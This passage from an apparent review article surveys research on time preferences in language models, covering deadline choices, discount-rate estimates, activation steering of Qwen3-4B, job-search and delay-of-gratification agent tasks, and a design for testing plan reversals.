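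Several larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that could pay by the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. The researchers argue that the Claude models did so with a simple rule, choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. The evidence for this is weak for Opus 4.7, because the later payment arrived in exactly ten years and a model that correctly compared the dates would also switch at ten years. Moving that payment to year four would separate the two explanations. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose answers depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

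This test measures whether a model takes a deadline into account, and even a model that discounts future rewards very steeply could pass it. The prompts without a deadline are better evidence about discounting. Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option in 94% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 88%. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amount, choosing $100,000 in 62.5% of the cases that offered it and $300,000 whenever it was offered.

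The same prompts test the questionnaire's estimate of k. With k = 0.0025 per day, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should take the $20,000. It chose the $100,000 in 97% of cases. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and the model may do the same. If so, a k measured with sums under $100 predicts decisions about large investments poorly.

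### Finding and changing the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used activation patching to find which parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 affect these choices. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's internal signals from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. They also estimated each component's influence mathematically and trained simple classifiers to identify the preference from the model's internal state. At layer 26, these classifiers were right 99.2% of the time.

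The methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, which is still about half of the network. An attention component in layer 24 (a part that moves information between words) had an especially strong effect. The researchers could also read an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from many of the same layers with over 95% accuracy. This region therefore contributes to choices about time, but it also does much else.

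They then tried to change the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state as it runs. The pattern pointed from short-term towards long-term answers. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Subtracting it pushed the model towards short-term answers, and its longer written answers shifted from strategy to urgent problems.

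The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Slightly stronger steering damaged text quality, and the study covers one small model and mainly one kind of financial choice. Steering changed how often the model favoured the long term at a single moment, but the experiments did not test whether a steered model would keep to a plan.

### Whose preference does the answer express?

Instructing a model is a much simpler way to change its choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models choices adapted from experiments on people, under prompts that emphasized either the future or the present. They call the resulting change the "manipulability of time orientation". Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt emphasized the future, but only partly adapted to the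 identity or location of the person they were deciding for. Models that handled the prompts correctly also favoured the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

A language model receives no money and has nothing to spend it on, so when it is asked to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, its answer may be advice to the user rather than a preference. A good adviser would recommend waiting unless the user needed the cash, because no bank pays 10% a day.

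Models may also imitate people in many of their answers. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offered models safe and risky options in invented currencies, and the models strongly favoured whichever currency people preferred. Both experiments suggest that a hyperbolic curve could come from human writing, which includes people's own choices and textbooks that describe them, although neither experiment was about delay.

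Copying the average person does not explain all the data, because models had a much lower k than people on the standard questionnaire. The models may have recognized the questionnaire, which comes from a 1999 study by Kirby and colleagues, and may have learned from later discussions that patient answers look sensible. That would help explain why k rose so much when the researchers changed the amounts, but a model without stable preferences could produce the same result.

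An agent that copies human impatience still acts impatiently, so its choices can be harmful. Imitation also makes its choices harder to predict, because human writing contains both impulsive and prudent characters, and the wording of a prompt can lead the model to imitate either.

### Choices over several steps

A better test would infer patience from what a model does in a task. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a simulated job search, in which a model receives one wage offer at a time and must accept it or keep looking. For example, suppose each offer is equally likely to be 50 or 100, a job lasts forever, and searching pays nothing. Accepting 50 now is worth 50/(1−γ). Rejecting it and holding out for 100 is worth

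50γ / [(1−γ)(1−γ/2)].

Holding out is better when the discount factor γ is above 2/3, so turning down 50 implies that a model's γ is at least 2/3. The researchers could estimate discounting this way, but some models' decisions did not fit any consistent preference. Steering the models also worked less reliably here than in simpler games about sharing money.

In the marshmallow task described earlier, whether an agent waits depends heavily on the character the model plays. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran the task 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. About 76% of agents waited to the end, and nearly all did when the researchers removed the instructions about age and craving for sweets. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 66.

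The agents' explanations also matched the characters they played. In the larger study by Bogdanov and colleagues, 54% of the "children" who gave in cited impulse or craving, while 64% of the "seniors" weighed costs against benefits. Requiring agents to question themselves made them slightly more likely to give in, and the effect was larger in the Gemini study. The delay in these tasks is only a sentence saying that another minute has passed, and the agent may get the next prompt a second later.

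A short-sighted choice may come from discounting or from a failure to plan. An agent that overuses a shared resource may care little about later rounds, or may not have considered them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models behaviour with separate parameters for the discount factor and the chance of looking only one step ahead. The explanations predict the same choices if the discount factor is 0. Otherwise, a large enough later reward will change the choice of an agent that discounts, while an agent that looks only one step ahead will ignore it.

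They applied this model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of up to five rounds, and compared the results with questionnaires. The language models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in the questionnaires, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. Preferences from the questionnaires did not reliably predict play, even in the final round, when planning no longer mattered. However, a description fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

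These questionnaires were about other people, inequality and the environment, so they are only indirect evidence about patience. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a model's answers about hypothetical money predict what it will do as an agent. Behaviour in one game did predict behaviour in others, which suggests that measuring what a model does in one task may be a better way to predict what it will do in another.

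### What a curve from one date can show

Even if a model's answers expressed a stable preference and fit a hyperbola, this would not show that the model breaks its plans.

Even a static reversal is partly inferred from these data. Every question in Mazeika and colleagues' study and in the MCQ-27 includes an immediate payment, so the models never chose between two future payments. A fitted hyperbola predicts such choices only if an agent compares two future dates using the weights it gives them today. Daniel Read found that people discount a period more when they consider it in parts, which suggests that this assumption can fail.

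A static reversal violates stationarity, one of Halevy's three properties. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) derives stationarity from the other two, time consistency and time invariance (only the delay from the present matters). An agent with a static reversal must therefore lack at least one of those two, but its day-0 answers alone are not enough to tell which. The group in *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) lacks time invariance but still keeps to its plans, like the pair with different discount factors who kept their day-0 weights.

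Time invariance arguably holds for language models. A model's parameters do not change between conversations, so if a prompt contains no date, the model should answer it the same way in January and in June. A model whose answers fit hyperbolic discounting would then give inconsistent advice. In January, it might tell a user to wait for the larger, later of two payments due in June, and then in a new conversation in June tell the same user to take the smaller one.

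This argument does not extend to an agent in the middle of a task. Its context may contain its earlier plan, the time elapsed and evidence that the promised reward is still available. Any of these could lead it to keep or update its original discount weights instead of restarting the discount curve. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether time invariance holds within a run.

The test for plan reversal described earlier compares three choices. If the options are 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later, the answers can be read as follows:

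| Day 0: payment on day 0 or day 1 | Day 0: payment on day 30 or day 31 | Day 30: payment on day 30 or day 31 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 100 | Static reversal and plan reversal |
| 100 | 110 | 110 | Static reversal, but the plan holds |
| 110 | 110 | 100 | Plan reversal without a static reversal |
| 110 | 110 | 110 | No reversal for these payments |

A questionnaire given on one date records only the two choices made on day 0. Researchers cannot use it to tell whether a hyperbolic agent breaks its plan or keeps it, and they would miss a plan reversal by an agent whose day-0 answers looked exponential.

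When researchers repeat the question on day 30, they should identify the payments by calendar date both times, because changing "in 30 days" to "today" could by itself change the answer. They should also present the options in both orders, since some of the models in the deadline test would have appeared to switch preferences whenever the order changed.
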